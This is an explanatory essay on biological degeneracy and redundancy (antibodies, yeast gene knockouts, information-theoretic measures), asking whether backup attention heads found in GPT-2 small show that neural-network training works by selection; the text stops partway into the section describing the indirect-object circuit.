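# Degeneracy and redundancy in trained neural networks as evidence for selectionist learning

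## What Edelman and Gally claimed about selection and degeneracy

In biology, degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function in some contexts and different functions in others. The genetic code is the textbook example, because several different three-letter DNA sequences can code for the same amino acid. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that degeneracy occurs at every level of life, from genes to populations, and that natural selection both requires it and inevitably produces it. Edelman had maintained since 1978 that brains also work by selection.

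The claim bears on artificial neural networks, such as those behind today's language models. When researchers remove part of a trained network, it often works almost as well as before because other parts compensate, though no engineer designed them as spares. If degeneracy is a mark of selection, these spare parts might be evidence that training amounts to selection, even if the people doing the training don't think of it that way. Whether this inference holds depends on exactly what Edelman and Gally claimed and on what else could produce spare parts.

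### Degenerate parts and redundant parts

The immune system is a good example of degeneracy. An antibody is a protein that binds to a foreign substance, called an antigen, and marks it for destruction. Cziko (1995), in *The Immune System*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, explains why many different antibodies can bind to the same antigen. An antigen's surface has many patches of different shapes where antibodies can bind, and antibodies vary widely in how strongly they bind to any given patch. A person's blood can therefore contain many structurally different antibodies that all mark the same bacterium. When exposed to a different bacterium, these antibodies no longer all act alike. Some still bind, some bind weakly, and most probably do nothing.

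A system is redundant when identical parts perform the same function. If an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps of the same model, either can do the other's job, but a design flaw that stops one in extreme cold will also stop the other. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, made the same distinction between redundancy and degeneracy and proposed formal measures of both.

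A system can keep working after losing one pump or one kind of antibody. Survival after a loss therefore shows that functions overlap somewhere, but not whether the overlap is redundancy or degeneracy. To find out, an experimenter has to test whether the two parts behave differently in another context. Structure alone isn't quite enough to tell, since two parts can look different and still behave alike in every situation anyone has tried.

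### Selection against instruction

In the first half of the twentieth century, Karl Landsteiner showed that animals make antibodies even against artificial chemicals that none of their ancestors could have met, so their genes could hardly contain a list of all the antibodies they might need. Breinl and Haurowitz proposed in 1930 that the antigen acts as a mould on which the body shapes a fitting antibody, and Linus Pauling developed the idea. This is instruction, in which the environment shapes the structure directly, with no prior variants to choose among. Jerne's *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955) proposed instead that the animal already has small numbers of every kind of antibody it can make. The abstract, as reprinted on the teaching site Immunopaedia, gives the antigen the "sole role" of carrying matching antibodies into cells, which then make more of the same.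 Frank Macfarlane Burnet developed this into the theory of clonal selection, in which the antigen stimulates cells that already carry a fitting antibody to divide. Both theories are selectionist because the variants exist first and the environment picks among them.

Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, applied the same opposition to the brain, and so to learning. In his theory of neuronal group selection, learning is mostly selection among circuits that already exist. He rejected the view that the world is like a computer tape full of information and the brain is like a computer that follows instructions. As a brain grows, its cells divide, migrate, stick together, branch and die in ways that genes guide but do not fully determine. This leaves each individual with a "primary repertoire" of neuronal groups, which are varied collectives of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected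 neurons. Experience then strengthens some populations of synapses (the junctions between neurons) and weakens others, without major changes in anatomy. Groups whose responses accompanied adaptive behaviour become more likely to respond when something similar happens again.

Researchers have long disputed whether Edelman's theory should be called Darwinian. Edelman himself pointed out that nothing in it reproduces, since experience amplifies some synapses over others, whereas evolution works through differences in the number of offspring. Fernando, Szathmary and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, class the theory as selectionist but not truly Darwinian because they find in it no units that copy themselves and pass on their variations. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, a modelling paper, adds that the theory as originally described has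 a single round of variation and selection, even if that round takes years, whereas evolution repeats the process many times. The theory still counts as selectionist despite these objections, because a selectionist explanation requires only that variants arose first and that some process kept the better ones.

Francis Crick raised a more fundamental objection in 1989. He held that the environment instructs the neuronal groups, which would make the theory instructionist rather than selectionist. Edelman answered that critics such as Crick had misunderstood selection. The dispute is hard to settle in general terms because the two processes can look alike. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, for instance, groups the computer models of Edelman's team with hill-climbing algorithms, which improve a solution step by step. Such an algorithm selects, in a minimal sense, if it tries small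 random changes and keeps the ones that help, but not if it calculates the direction of improvement and moves that way, because it then produces no variants to reject.

### The argument of 2001

The 2001 argument concerns evolution, and it has four steps.

1. Selection needs a varied population. Where all the members are alike, none can do better than another, and there is nothing to keep or discard.
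2. Several networks of genes contribute to each trait. (A gene network is a set of genes that switch one another on and off.)
3. Selection cannot assign responsibility for a trait to particular genes. An organism survives and breeds, or fails to, as a whole, with all its genes aboard.
4. So selection keeps overlapping systems. Organisms that build the same trait by partly different routes all get through, and nothing in the process singles out one route as the proper one and strips away the rest.

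The argument depends mostly on the premise about responsibility, which is too strong if read strictly. In species that reproduce sexually, each generation reshuffles the genes, so a given gene appears in many different combinations and selection slowly sorts genes by their average contribution. A weaker form of the premise seems safe, though, and may be all that the argument needs. If two sets of genes produce a trait equally well, selection favors neither, so it does not tend to reduce several ways of producing the trait to one.

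There is also a gap between failing to remove a spare system and keeping it. Mutations pile up in every gene. An organism that loses a pure duplicate to mutation is none the worse for it, so over long periods duplicates ought to decay. A degenerate system has some protection, because it does other work of its own and an organism that loses it pays for that elsewhere. If this is right, the argument supports degeneracy a good deal better than it supports redundancy. It also means that the question of which one a given system has is more than a quibble about words. (Experiments that knock out single genes bear on this, and on the premise about several networks per trait.)

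Edelman and Gally contrasted evolution with engineering. An engineer gives each part its job, plans redundancy where a failure would be serious, and avoids unplanned interactions. Evolution has no planning stage, so no one rules out interactions in advance, and a chance interaction that happens to help can stay. Edelman and Gally added that if people deliberately built degenerate systems, those systems would be selective and not instructive. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, is less strict. He presents degeneracy as a design principle that other disciplines could use to make engineered systems more robust and adaptive, which suggests that an engineer could put it in directly.

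Neural networks make Edelman and Gally's 2001 remark testable. Edelman had already distinguished his theory from "connectionist" models, the family of artificial networks from which today's descend, because they store information in individual connections between single neurons. He had also insisted that reentry, the back-and-forth signalling between brain areas on which his theory relies, is different from feedback, which he described as error correction with defined inputs and outputs. His description of feedback is a fair description of how people train neural networks now, so by his criteria such training probably counts as instruction. If it produces degenerate parts anyway, either the remark is false or the distinction between selection and instruction has to be redrawn.

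### A prerequisite and a product

Edelman and Gally claimed that degeneracy is both a prerequisite and an inescapable product of natural selection. These claims are easy to confuse, but they have quite different consequences for using degeneracy as evidence.

The prerequisite claim is about a population before selection acts on it, where the structurally different things are whole organisms with different genes. Variety among these organisms fits the definition of degeneracy when they all manage to live but would fare differently if conditions changed. Selection needs this kind of variety, because if every variant did equally well in every context there would be nothing to select. The product claim is about what one finds after selection has acted, when the different structures include overlapping systems inside a single organism. A varied population could in principle consist of organisms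 with no internal overlap, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

If the prerequisite claim is true, some degeneracy existed before selection began, and something other than selection produced it. In Edelman's theory of the brain, the source is the variability of development, which he described as an "unavoidable generation of diversity". He considered this stage partly selective too, because many cells die during it, but cell death can only select from variety that already exists. In a neural network, the counterpart is the random initial weights. The prerequisite claim therefore doesn't support the inference that selection made a system because the system is degenerate. At most, it follows that selection could have started there. The claim even weakens the inference somewhat, because it implies that degeneracy can arise without selection.

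Only the claim that degeneracy is a product of selection could support the inference from degeneracy to selection. Under that claim, selection need not have favoured degeneracy for its own sake. It favours organisms that see or digest well, and the overlap in function is a by-product. Degeneracy is good evidence of selection if nothing else produces it.

### When a finding supports selection

The sawdust point has an exact form. Let S be the hypothesis that selection produced some system, R a rival hypothesis, and E a finding. Probability theory gives

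P(S | E) / P(R | E) = [ P(E | S) / P(E | R) ] × [ P(S) / P(R) ].

The left side is the odds on selection against its rival once the finding is in, and the last bracket is the odds beforehand. The finding does all its work through the middle bracket, the likelihood ratio: how probable the finding is if selection happened, divided by how probable it is if the rival story is true. A finding supports selection only so far as it is likelier under selection than under the rivals. One rival is instruction. Another is a by-product explanation, on which the trait is a side effect of something else and has no history of being favoured for what it does. A network with far more parts than its task demands might, for example, end up with overlapping ones just because there was room. (The overlap in the 2001 argument is a side effect as well, but a side effect of selection. The rival here is a side effect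 of something else.)

If selection always yields degeneracy, as claimed, P(E | S) is 1. Finding degeneracy then multiplies the odds on selection by 1 divided by the probability of degeneracy under the rival. This factor is large if degeneracy is rare without selection, but only about 1.1 if the rival yields degeneracy nine times in ten. Finding that a system has no degeneracy takes the odds to zero. Few people would hold to a literal "always", so the table uses a P(E | S) of 95%. The percentages are invented for illustration.

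| How often the rival process yields degeneracy | Finding degeneracy multiplies the odds on selection by | Its absence multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 0.5 |

The claim that selection always yields degeneracy mainly makes a lack of degeneracy evidence against selection. Finding degeneracy is only weak evidence for selection unless degeneracy is rare without it. We can't infer from the claim how rare that is, so someone has to study systems that selection didn't produce. Failing to find degeneracy is also weaker evidence than showing there is none, because parts may overlap only in contexts that nobody has tried.

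The dispute over antibodies shows what discriminating evidence looks like. That antibodies fit their antigens so well was no help, because both theories predicted it. Cziko lists four findings that Jerne raised against the template theory:

- Antibody production speeds up during the first response. If each antibody needs an antigen as its mould, the antibodies should not so quickly outnumber the moulds. Cells that divide into more cells of the same kind have no such limit.
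- A second exposure brings a much faster response than the first. The body destroys the antigen, and the moulds with it, so on the template theory the second response should look like the first. Selection leaves an enlarged stock of the right cells.
- Antibodies remain in the body long after the antigen has gone, although immunologists believed that the cells producing them were short-lived.
- Antibodies made late in a response usually bind better than early ones. The template theory gave no reason to expect this. Neither did clonal selection as first stated, and immunologists later explained it by random mutation in the multiplying cells followed by further selection.

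The first three findings are about what the immune system does before, during and after contact with the antigen. Later, in 1976, Susumu Tonegawa discovered that antibody genes come as fragments that developing cells shuffle at random, which bore directly on whether the variants exist before the antigen arrives.

Edelman's evidence for his theory of the brain does much less well on the same test. He named one prediction whose failure should refute the theory, that neuronal groups exist as the targets of selection. In support, he cited experiments in which neighbouring neurons in a cat's visual cortex fired in step, at about 40 cycles a second, for as long as a moving bar was in view. That is decent evidence for groups, but a brain shaped by instruction could also contain neighbouring neurons that fire together, so the likelihood ratio between selection and instruction is probably close to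 one.

### Why a finished structure does not show its history

A selectionist explanation is a claim about the past, that variants arose and some process kept the better ones. Two neural networks could have identical parameters even if one programmer produced hers by repeatedly generating many random variants and keeping the best, while another produced his by repeatedly calculating a correction and applying it. The selectionist explanation would be true only of the first network, but no test on the finished networks could tell them apart.

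The finished structure can still count as evidence when the rival histories would tend to leave different structures. Lederberg (1959) gives an example in *Genes and Antibodies*, written while it was still open whether antibodies form by selection or instruction. He proposed that each antibody has its own amino acid sequence, which determines its binding shape. Theories of instruction usually assumed one common sequence that folds differently around different antigens. Chemists could look for this difference in the molecule itself, although Lederberg judged the chemical evidence "far from decisive" at the time. He also reported that the immunologist Fred Karush rejected the proposal because an antigen could scarcely dictate a sequence. Lederberg answered that this was perhaps an argument against instruction.

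On the "selected effects" theory in philosophy, the function of a trait is whatever selection favoured it for doing. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, calls it a common misunderstanding that only natural selection over evolutionary time can give a trait a function in this sense; the brain structures that underlie reading are too recent to have evolved for it. For a neural network, the relevant history is its training run. Anyone who claims that selection produced the network's spare parts must show that training involved variants and a process that kept some and discarded others. The selection could instead have come from researchers who tried several designs and published the best, but that is a different kind of selection at a different level.

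### Neural networks and how researchers remove parts of them

A neural network is a long calculation that contains many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually means gradient descent, which starts from random weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures the error, and calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the step size. The program does not keep a population of rival networks or discard any. The quantity ∂L/∂w, computed separately for every weight, also looks a lot like the assignment of responsibility that selection supposedly cannot make, though whether it really is one needs an argument.

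Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each position it maintains a running sum, the residual stream, which is a long list of numbers. Every component adds its output to this sum, and later components take their input from it. Some components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. If the text is "Mary lent John a book, and later John thanked", a head might copy the name "Mary" to the last position. Others are feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. At the end, the model converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

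The components all add their outputs to one sum, so if any one of them is removed, later components still receive the rest of the sum, slightly changed. This follows from the architecture and would hold for a transformer with random weights, so some tolerance of missing parts may have nothing to do with training.

Researchers ablate a component to find out what it does. They replace its output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on some other text, and see what changes. They leave the weights fixed, so the network can't relearn anything. The direct effect of a component is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, excluding its influence on later components. The total effect is the whole change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and later components can respond.

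Suppose a head's own output adds 2 to the logit of "Mary". If the later components all behaved as before, ablating the head would lower that logit by 2. If it falls by only 0.6, the later components made up a net 1.4. This figure is net because ablation can also deprive later components of useful input, which offsets some of their compensation. When later heads depend on what an early head copied, for example, the early head may have a direct effect near zero and a large total effect. To call the compensation degenerate, a researcher would have to identify the later components that provided it and show that, on other texts, they do something the ablated head does not.

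## Gene knockouts and the difference between degenerate and redundant parts

Geneticists knock out a gene by disabling it to see how the organism fares without it. In 2001, Edelman and Gally used such experiments to argue that degeneracy is common. They wrote that up to 30% of knockouts have little or no evident effect, and cited a screen of more than 500 yeast genes in which fewer than half of the deletions slowed growth. The argument is that if an organism can do without a gene it normally uses, something else must be performing that gene's function.

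Mice that lack myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, are fertile and exercise normally. *Disruption of myoglobin in mice induces multiple compensatory mechanisms* (Gödecke et al., 1999) reports that their hearts had denser capillaries and higher blood flow, and that their blood contained more red cells. Capillaries and red cells are structurally very different from myoglobin and have many other functions in a normal mouse. The 2001 argument would be strong if every silent knockout were like this one.

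### What a silent knockout can mean

The yeast screen appears to be the one in *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion and parallel analysis* (Winzeler and colleagues, 1999). They replaced each gene with a short DNA barcode, grew the deletion strains together, and tracked how fast each barcode became rarer. About 40% of the strains grew more slowly in rich or minimal medium.

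Geneticists have since deleted nearly every yeast gene one at a time. According to *Power provides protection*, about a fifth of the genes are essential for growth, and deleting another two fifths has no detectable effect under standard laboratory conditions. Yeast can live without the remaining genes, roughly two fifths, but deleting them has a detectable effect. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* puts the share of deletions that affect neither viability nor growth rate at about 80%, but that is probably the share of genes that yeast can survive without, including those whose deletion affects growth.

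A gene knockout with no detectable effect may still have a small one. If a knockout strain grows 0.1% more slowly per generation than a healthy strain, its abundance relative to the healthy strain falls by only about 2% over 20 generations, which is easy to miss. After 5,000 generations, its relative abundance is less than 1% of its starting value. Natural selection can therefore act on differences too small to detect in a laboratory.

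A gene may also be unnecessary under laboratory conditions. Deleting yeast's genes for digesting the sugar galactose does no harm when the food is glucose, because the cell doesn't need them and no other part has to compensate. Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, ran 1,144 assays on the deletion strains under chemical and environmental stresses and found that 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one assay.

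This finding rules out the idea that most of the genome consists of pure spares, since a pure spare would be dispensable in every condition. But it doesn't show that silent knockouts are cases of degeneracy. A gene whose knockout is silent in rich medium might share a function with other genes there and do something of its own under stress, which is degeneracy. Or it might do nothing in rich medium, which is specialisation. Only an experiment that finds the part that does the missing gene's work can distinguish the two.

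### Whether duplicates or unrelated genes provide the cover

When deleting a gene has little effect, a surviving copy of that gene may be compensating for the loss. Genes sometimes duplicate by accident, and yeast's ancestors once duplicated their whole genome. Alternatively, several genes with no common ancestry may compensate together.

The direct way to test whether two genes compensate for each other is to delete both. Suppose yeast without gene A grows at 95% of the normal rate and yeast without gene B at 90%. If the genes work separately, the double mutant should grow at about 0.95 × 0.90, or 86%. If it dies instead, each gene was probably compensating for the loss of the other. Comparing the sequences of A and B then shows whether the genes are related. The test works well for pairs, but it may miss compensation that comes from small adjustments in dozens of genes, because no single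 gene provides it.

In *Robustness against mutations in genetic networks of yeast*, Andreas Wagner (2000) tested statistically whether duplicate genes explain robustness to mutation. If they do, losing a gene should do less harm when it has a very similar duplicate than when its duplicate has diverged. Wagner compared the growth of yeast mutants with how closely the missing gene resembled its nearest relative, both in sequence and in when the cell used it. He found no relation and concluded that interactions among unrelated genes are the main cause of robustness to mutation. However, his sample was small, so the lack of a correlation is not strong evidence that none exists.

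Gu and colleagues (2003), in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, repeated the comparison with growth data for nearly the whole genome, and this time found the relation. Deleting a gene generally did less harm if it had a duplicate, and more similar duplicates were more likely to compensate. Deleting the more heavily used copy did more harm. They estimated that duplicates account for at least a quarter of the deletions that had no effect.

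A quarter still leaves most of the silent deletions unexplained, and unrelated genes may account for only a small part of the rest. In *Metabolic network analysis of the causes and evolution of enzyme dispensability in yeast*, Papp and colleagues (2004) used a computer model of yeast metabolism that correctly predicted the effect of 88% of the knockouts they checked. In the model, 37 to 68% of the dispensable genes were not needed in the conditions tested. Duplicates covered for 15 to 28%, and the network rerouted its chemistry through unrelated genes for only 4 to 17%. The model covers only enzymes, and the ranges are wide.

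The review *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction* attributes most of the compensation in yeast to unrelated genes, but another review, *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks*, notes that other researchers have challenged this view. Duplicate genes seem to matter more than Wagner's analysis suggested.

Even if this question were settled, we would not know how much of the backup is degenerate. Duplicate genes start out identical and then diverge, so an old pair may share one function and differ in others. Whitacre's *Degeneracy* gives the example of the adhesins, a family of yeast genes. Their proteins normally play separate roles in development but can stand in for one another when the cell changes how much of each it makes, so the genes are degenerate even though they are related.

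Compensation by unrelated genes is not always degeneracy, either. When a cell reroutes its metabolism, perhaps no single part performs the lost function, and the system reaches the same result by another path. Wagner calls this distributed robustness. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) lists the term as a synonym for degeneracy, but Whitacre distinguishes the two. He holds that distributed robustness accounts for a large share of biological robustness and that the total contribution of degeneracy is unknown.

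### How overlapping genes could arise and persist

Suppose that some of the cover is degenerate. Biologists have several explanations of how it got there, and they give selection very different jobs.

The most direct explanation is that selection favoured robustness itself. Organisms whose genes could compensate for one another survived mutations that killed their rivals, so this ability spread. Wagner thought the robustness in his yeast data had probably evolved this way. *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome* also argues for this explanation, and describes how a gene that lies on the pathways between many others could dampen a disturbance before it spreads. But the advantage is small. If one organism in a thousand carries a new harmful mutation, hiding all such mutations raises average survival by at most 0.1%.

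Heat, hunger and chance fluctuations inside the cell affect every organism, so protection against them is worth far more than protection against mutations. Robustness to mutation could therefore be a side effect of robustness to these other disturbances. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, found that the genes that buffer yeast against environmental or random change also buffer it against mutations, and about equally well. A cell that can cope with a shortage of some protein can do so whether the cause is cold weather or a broken gene. This finding fits the side-effect explanation. It would also fit the reverse, in which selection favoured robustness to mutation and environmental robustness was the side effect, but that is much less likely because robustness to mutation brings a much smaller advantage.

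Neither explanation deals with the worry that spare genes decay. Nowak, Boerlijst and colleagues (1997), in *Evolution of genetic redundancy*, built a simple genetic model to find out when two genes with the same function can both last. If the genes are equally good and equally prone to mutation, nothing actively removes either, though chance may eventually do so in a finite population. In three other cases the overlap is stable:

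- One gene does the job better but mutates more often, so the worse gene stays useful as a fallback.
- One gene also has a job of its own. Selection protects it for that job, and the overlap survives too if mutations rarely destroy the shared ability alone.
- Development sometimes goes wrong even when the genes are intact, so that a backup helps in every generation.

In the last case, even rare accidents are enough for selection to keep a backup gene working in most of the population. Suppose an organism has one copy of each gene, and gene A fails by accident in one individual in 10,000, which then dies unless gene B works. Losing B therefore raises an individual's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. If mutation breaks B in one birth in a million, selection removes broken copies as fast as mutation makes them when about 1% of the population carries one (the mutation rate divided by the added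 chance of death).

Only the second case favours degenerate parts, and the 2001 argument omits the condition that case depends on. A gene's other functions protect it from being lost, but they don't necessarily preserve the function it shares with other genes.

Duplicate genes can also persist by splitting a function between them. Force and colleagues (1999) described this process in *Preservation of duplicate genes by complementary, degenerative mutations*, where "degenerative" means damaging and is unrelated to degeneracy. For example, a gene might be active in both muscle and nerve, with a separate switch for each. After a duplication, one copy loses its nerve switch, which does no harm because the other copy still has one. The other copy then loses its muscle switch. The organism now needs both genes to do what one did before, and selection will remove any mutant that loses either. The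 copies overlap during the transition, but by the end neither can replace the other, so the presence of two copies does not prove that one backs up the other.

Constructive neutral evolution, which Arlin Stoltzfus (1999) set out in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution*, generalises this idea. One component happens to be able to make up for a defect in another, so mutations that cause the defect do no harm and can spread by chance. Once they have spread, the system can't do without the first component. Going back would take a particular repair, whereas many different mutations could make the system more dependent, so it tends to grow more complicated without working any better. Finnigan and colleagues (2012) reconstructed what looks like a case of this in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*. A ring in a protein pump contains three kinds of subunit in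 fungi but only two in most other organisms. They found that a gene had duplicated and each copy had then lost some of the contacts its ancestor could make, so the ring came to need both.

Whitacre proposes that degeneracy also makes evolution easier. He cites simulations that compared systems of redundant proteins with systems of degenerate ones, where both systems had the same sum of protein functions. Both withstood mutations, but mutations to the redundant systems led to few new traits, while the degenerate systems were "exceptionally evolvable".

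Degenerate systems are robust partly because spare capacity in one place can cover a shortage elsewhere. Suppose three workers are on tasks 1, 2 and 3, and each can also do the next task. If task 4 needs another worker and task 1 can spare one, each worker moves up one task. A spare worker who could do only task 1 would not help. This shows a benefit of degeneracy, but a benefit to distant descendants is a poor explanation of why the overlap between parts arose, because selection mostly acts on how organisms fare now.

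### Whether overlap is a mark of selection in biology

All of these processes happen in organisms that have been under natural selection throughout their history. Calculating the likelihood ratio requires knowing how often degeneracy arises without selection, and biology therefore has no cases in which to measure this.

The explanations differ on the role of selection. If robustness is a side effect of coping with heat and hunger, Edelman and Gally's 2001 claim stands, because they never required that selection favour degeneracy for its own sake. Under constructive neutral evolution, the organisms with the extra overlap were never fitter than the others, and selection only removed those that stopped working. On this account, selection explains the pump's function, but the complexity of its ring is a by-product. So a biologist who finds overlapping parts in an organism can't conclude that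 selection favoured the overlap, even when selection clearly shaped the organism.

Models can partly substitute for the missing cases. *Early effects of gene duplication on the robustness and phenotypic variability* reports on a random sample of 1,000 model gene networks that all produced the same pattern of gene activity. On average, 81% of mutations left that pattern unchanged. The networks had not evolved and were chosen only for producing the pattern, which resembles a single round of selection for function. Networks that can do a job therefore seem to tolerate many mutations even without selection for robustness.

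That is evidence about tolerance but not quite about degeneracy, since the sample may contain connections that don't matter. Still, it makes it hard to defend a low value for P(degeneracy | no selection for it). In biology, degeneracy seems to be decent evidence that a system is complicated and does something, but weak evidence for any particular history.

### Measuring degeneracy and redundancy

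Tononi and colleagues wanted numbers that would separate degeneracy from redundancy. Their measures use entropy, written H, which is the average uncertainty about a quantity. The mutual information between a set of parts A and an output O is

MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O),

which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are unrelated.

Mutual information has no direction, and two variables may share it because a third drives both. The experimenter therefore injects random noise into the chosen parts and leaves the rest of the system alone. Any relation between those parts and the output then shows that the parts affect the output. This is similar to ablation, but it perturbs the parts instead of removing them.

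For a system X of n parts, redundancy is the sum of what the parts do one at a time, minus what they do together:

R = Σ MI(one part; O) − MI(all parts; O).

Degeneracy takes in groups of every size k, from one part up to all n:

D = Σₖ [ average MI(k parts; O) − (k/n) × MI(all parts; O) ].

If every part had its own separate influence, half the parts would have half the influence of the whole, and each bracket would be zero. D is large when the whole system has a lot of influence on the output and small groups of parts already have much of that influence. An equivalent form splits the system in two in every possible way and compares the halves with the whole. *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) gives this form with a plain sum over the splits, although its text describes an average. The two forms of D are equal only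 if the average is used.

### A worked example with four dials

Suppose a machine has four dials, each with positions 0, 1 and 2, and two output pointers that also have three positions and wrap around from 2 to 0. We perturb a group of dials by spinning them at random and leaving the others at 0. One unit of information is the amount needed to name one dial's position, about 1.58 bits.

In the machine with identical copies, every dial moves the first pointer forward by its setting. Spinning one dial makes that pointer random, which is 1 unit, and spinning all four has the same effect.

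In the machine with overlapping but different parts, dial A moves the first pointer, dial B moves the second, dial C moves both forward, and dial D moves the first forward and the second backward. Any one dial has 1 unit of influence. Any two dials control both pointers completely, for 2 units, so a third adds nothing. For comparison, the table includes a machine with four pointers and a separate dial for each.

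| Machine | MI, 1 dial | MI, 2 dials | MI, 3 dials | MI, 4 dials | Redundancy R | Degeneracy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Overlapping, different | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For the overlapping machine, R = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) − 2 = 2, and D = (1 − 0.5) + (2 − 1) + (2 − 1.5) + (2 − 2) = 2. For the copies, R = 4 − 1 = 3 and D = 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.5.

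The overlapping machine can lose dial A and still move the first pointer without moving the second. Turning C and D one step each moves the first pointer two steps, and their effects on the second cancel. No remaining dial is a copy of A, but C and D together can replace it.

The copies score lower on degeneracy but above zero, so the measure does not ignore redundancy. The gap widens with the number of dials. When n dials control r pointers and any r of the dials control all the pointers, R = n − r and D = r(n − r)/2. Such a wiring exists only if the dials have enough positions. Ten copies (r = 1) give D = 4.5, ten separate dials (r = 10) give 0, and ten dials that share five pointers give 12.5.

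With only two parts, D is exactly half of R whatever the parts do, so the measures can't distinguish a degenerate pair from a redundant one. To tell them apart, the experimenter must include at least a third part or return to the basic test of whether the two parts behave differently in another context.

### What the simulated networks showed

Tononi and colleagues applied the measures to simulated neural systems with different wiring. Degeneracy was low where each element affected the output independently, and also where many elements affected it in the same way and had no independent effects. It was high where many different elements could affect the output similarly and could also act independently. The dial formula also has low values at both ends and a peak in the middle.

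They also selected networks for high degeneracy and found that these networks had high complexity, which they defined as the average mutual information between subsets of a system. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* describes this measure as low when all elements are independent or all change in lockstep, and highest in between. The link between degeneracy and complexity is less surprising than it sounds, because their formulas are similar and both give low values at these two extremes. The simulation selected for degeneracy directly, so it doesn't show whether selection for an ordinary task would produce degeneracy as a by-product, as the 2001 argument requires.

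### Using the measures on larger and artificial networks

Kocaoglu and Alexander applied the degeneracy measure to random Boolean networks, simple models of gene regulation in which each node is on or off and follows a logical rule. Each network had ten nodes, five of them chosen at random as the output. At first, cutting connections unexpectedly raised the measured degeneracy. They traced this to isolated nodes whose activity never changed, which the measure did not distinguish from robust ones. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered degeneracy, which was lowest when all connections were cut.

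These networks were randomly wired, with no selection or training, yet the intact ones scored higher than those with every connection cut. By this measure, then, some degeneracy can arise without selection. However, small positive scores deserve little weight, because average degeneracy stayed above zero even in the fully cut networks. This may be because the perturbed nodes could also be output nodes. Single networks sometimes had negative scores, for which Kocaoglu and Alexander could find no clear biological meaning.

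The bigger obstacle is size. A system of 100 on-off nodes has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10³⁰, and estimating the entropies properly would require visiting them many times. Kocaoglu and Alexander call the calculation unfeasible even for moderately sized networks. Averaging over every group of parts has the same problem. GPT-2 small, an early and relatively small language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups. Researchers could sample groups at random, but they would still have to estimate the entropy of outputs with thousands of dimensions.

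Albert and colleagues also point out that the redundancy measure gives a single number and does not identify the redundant parts. Their own measure uses the wiring diagram. It deletes as many connections as possible while ensuring that every node can still reach the same nodes as before, with the same positive or negative sign. The score is the fraction of connections deleted. This method identifies the spare connections and handles networks with thousands of nodes, but it ignores what the connections do in operation, so it can't test for degeneracy.

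Other researchers have kept the words and changed the quantities:

- Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, define degeneracy as the entropy of a system's beliefs about what caused its sensations. If a cup has moved and either hand could equally well have lifted it, the degeneracy is 1 bit. Redundancy is how far the beliefs had to shift from where they started. They used these definitions on a simulated model that repeats words, and cut its connections. Neither quantity belongs to a particular part, so neither can identify a backup.
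- Dey and Marchetti (2025), in *Notes on Degeneracy and Robustness*, count the pairs of elements in a communication network that can do the same job and differ in structure by more than a set threshold. This would count two pumps of different makes that behave identically in every situation. On the definition in use here, such pumps are not degenerate.

Work on artificial networks has moved towards related measures. *Shannon invariants* (2025) proposes a scalable way to break down the information that many parts carry jointly, meant for both biological and artificial neural networks. For language models, Mechanistic Validity's *C02 — Conditional Mutual Information* describes a test that measures how much a single attention head's output reveals about the model's answer once the outputs of the other heads are known. A head that adds almost nothing counts as redundant. If ablating such a head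 still does a lot of damage, the page suggests backup circuits as the explanation. An exact copy of another head and a structurally different head that carries the same information on the test texts would both score near zero, so the test can't distinguish redundancy from degeneracy. None of these works computes the 1999 measures for a language model.

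## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backup components in a language model are a few attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-weight model from 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across them in *Interpretability in the Wild* while tracing how the model completes one kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, credit that work with first discovering self-repair. Self-repair is the part of an ablated component's direct effect that later changes in the same computation make up for, without retraining. Researchers keep returning to GPT-2 small because nobody has mapped the backups of any other model head by head.

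### The indirect-object task and its circuit

The task is to continue a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". A simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

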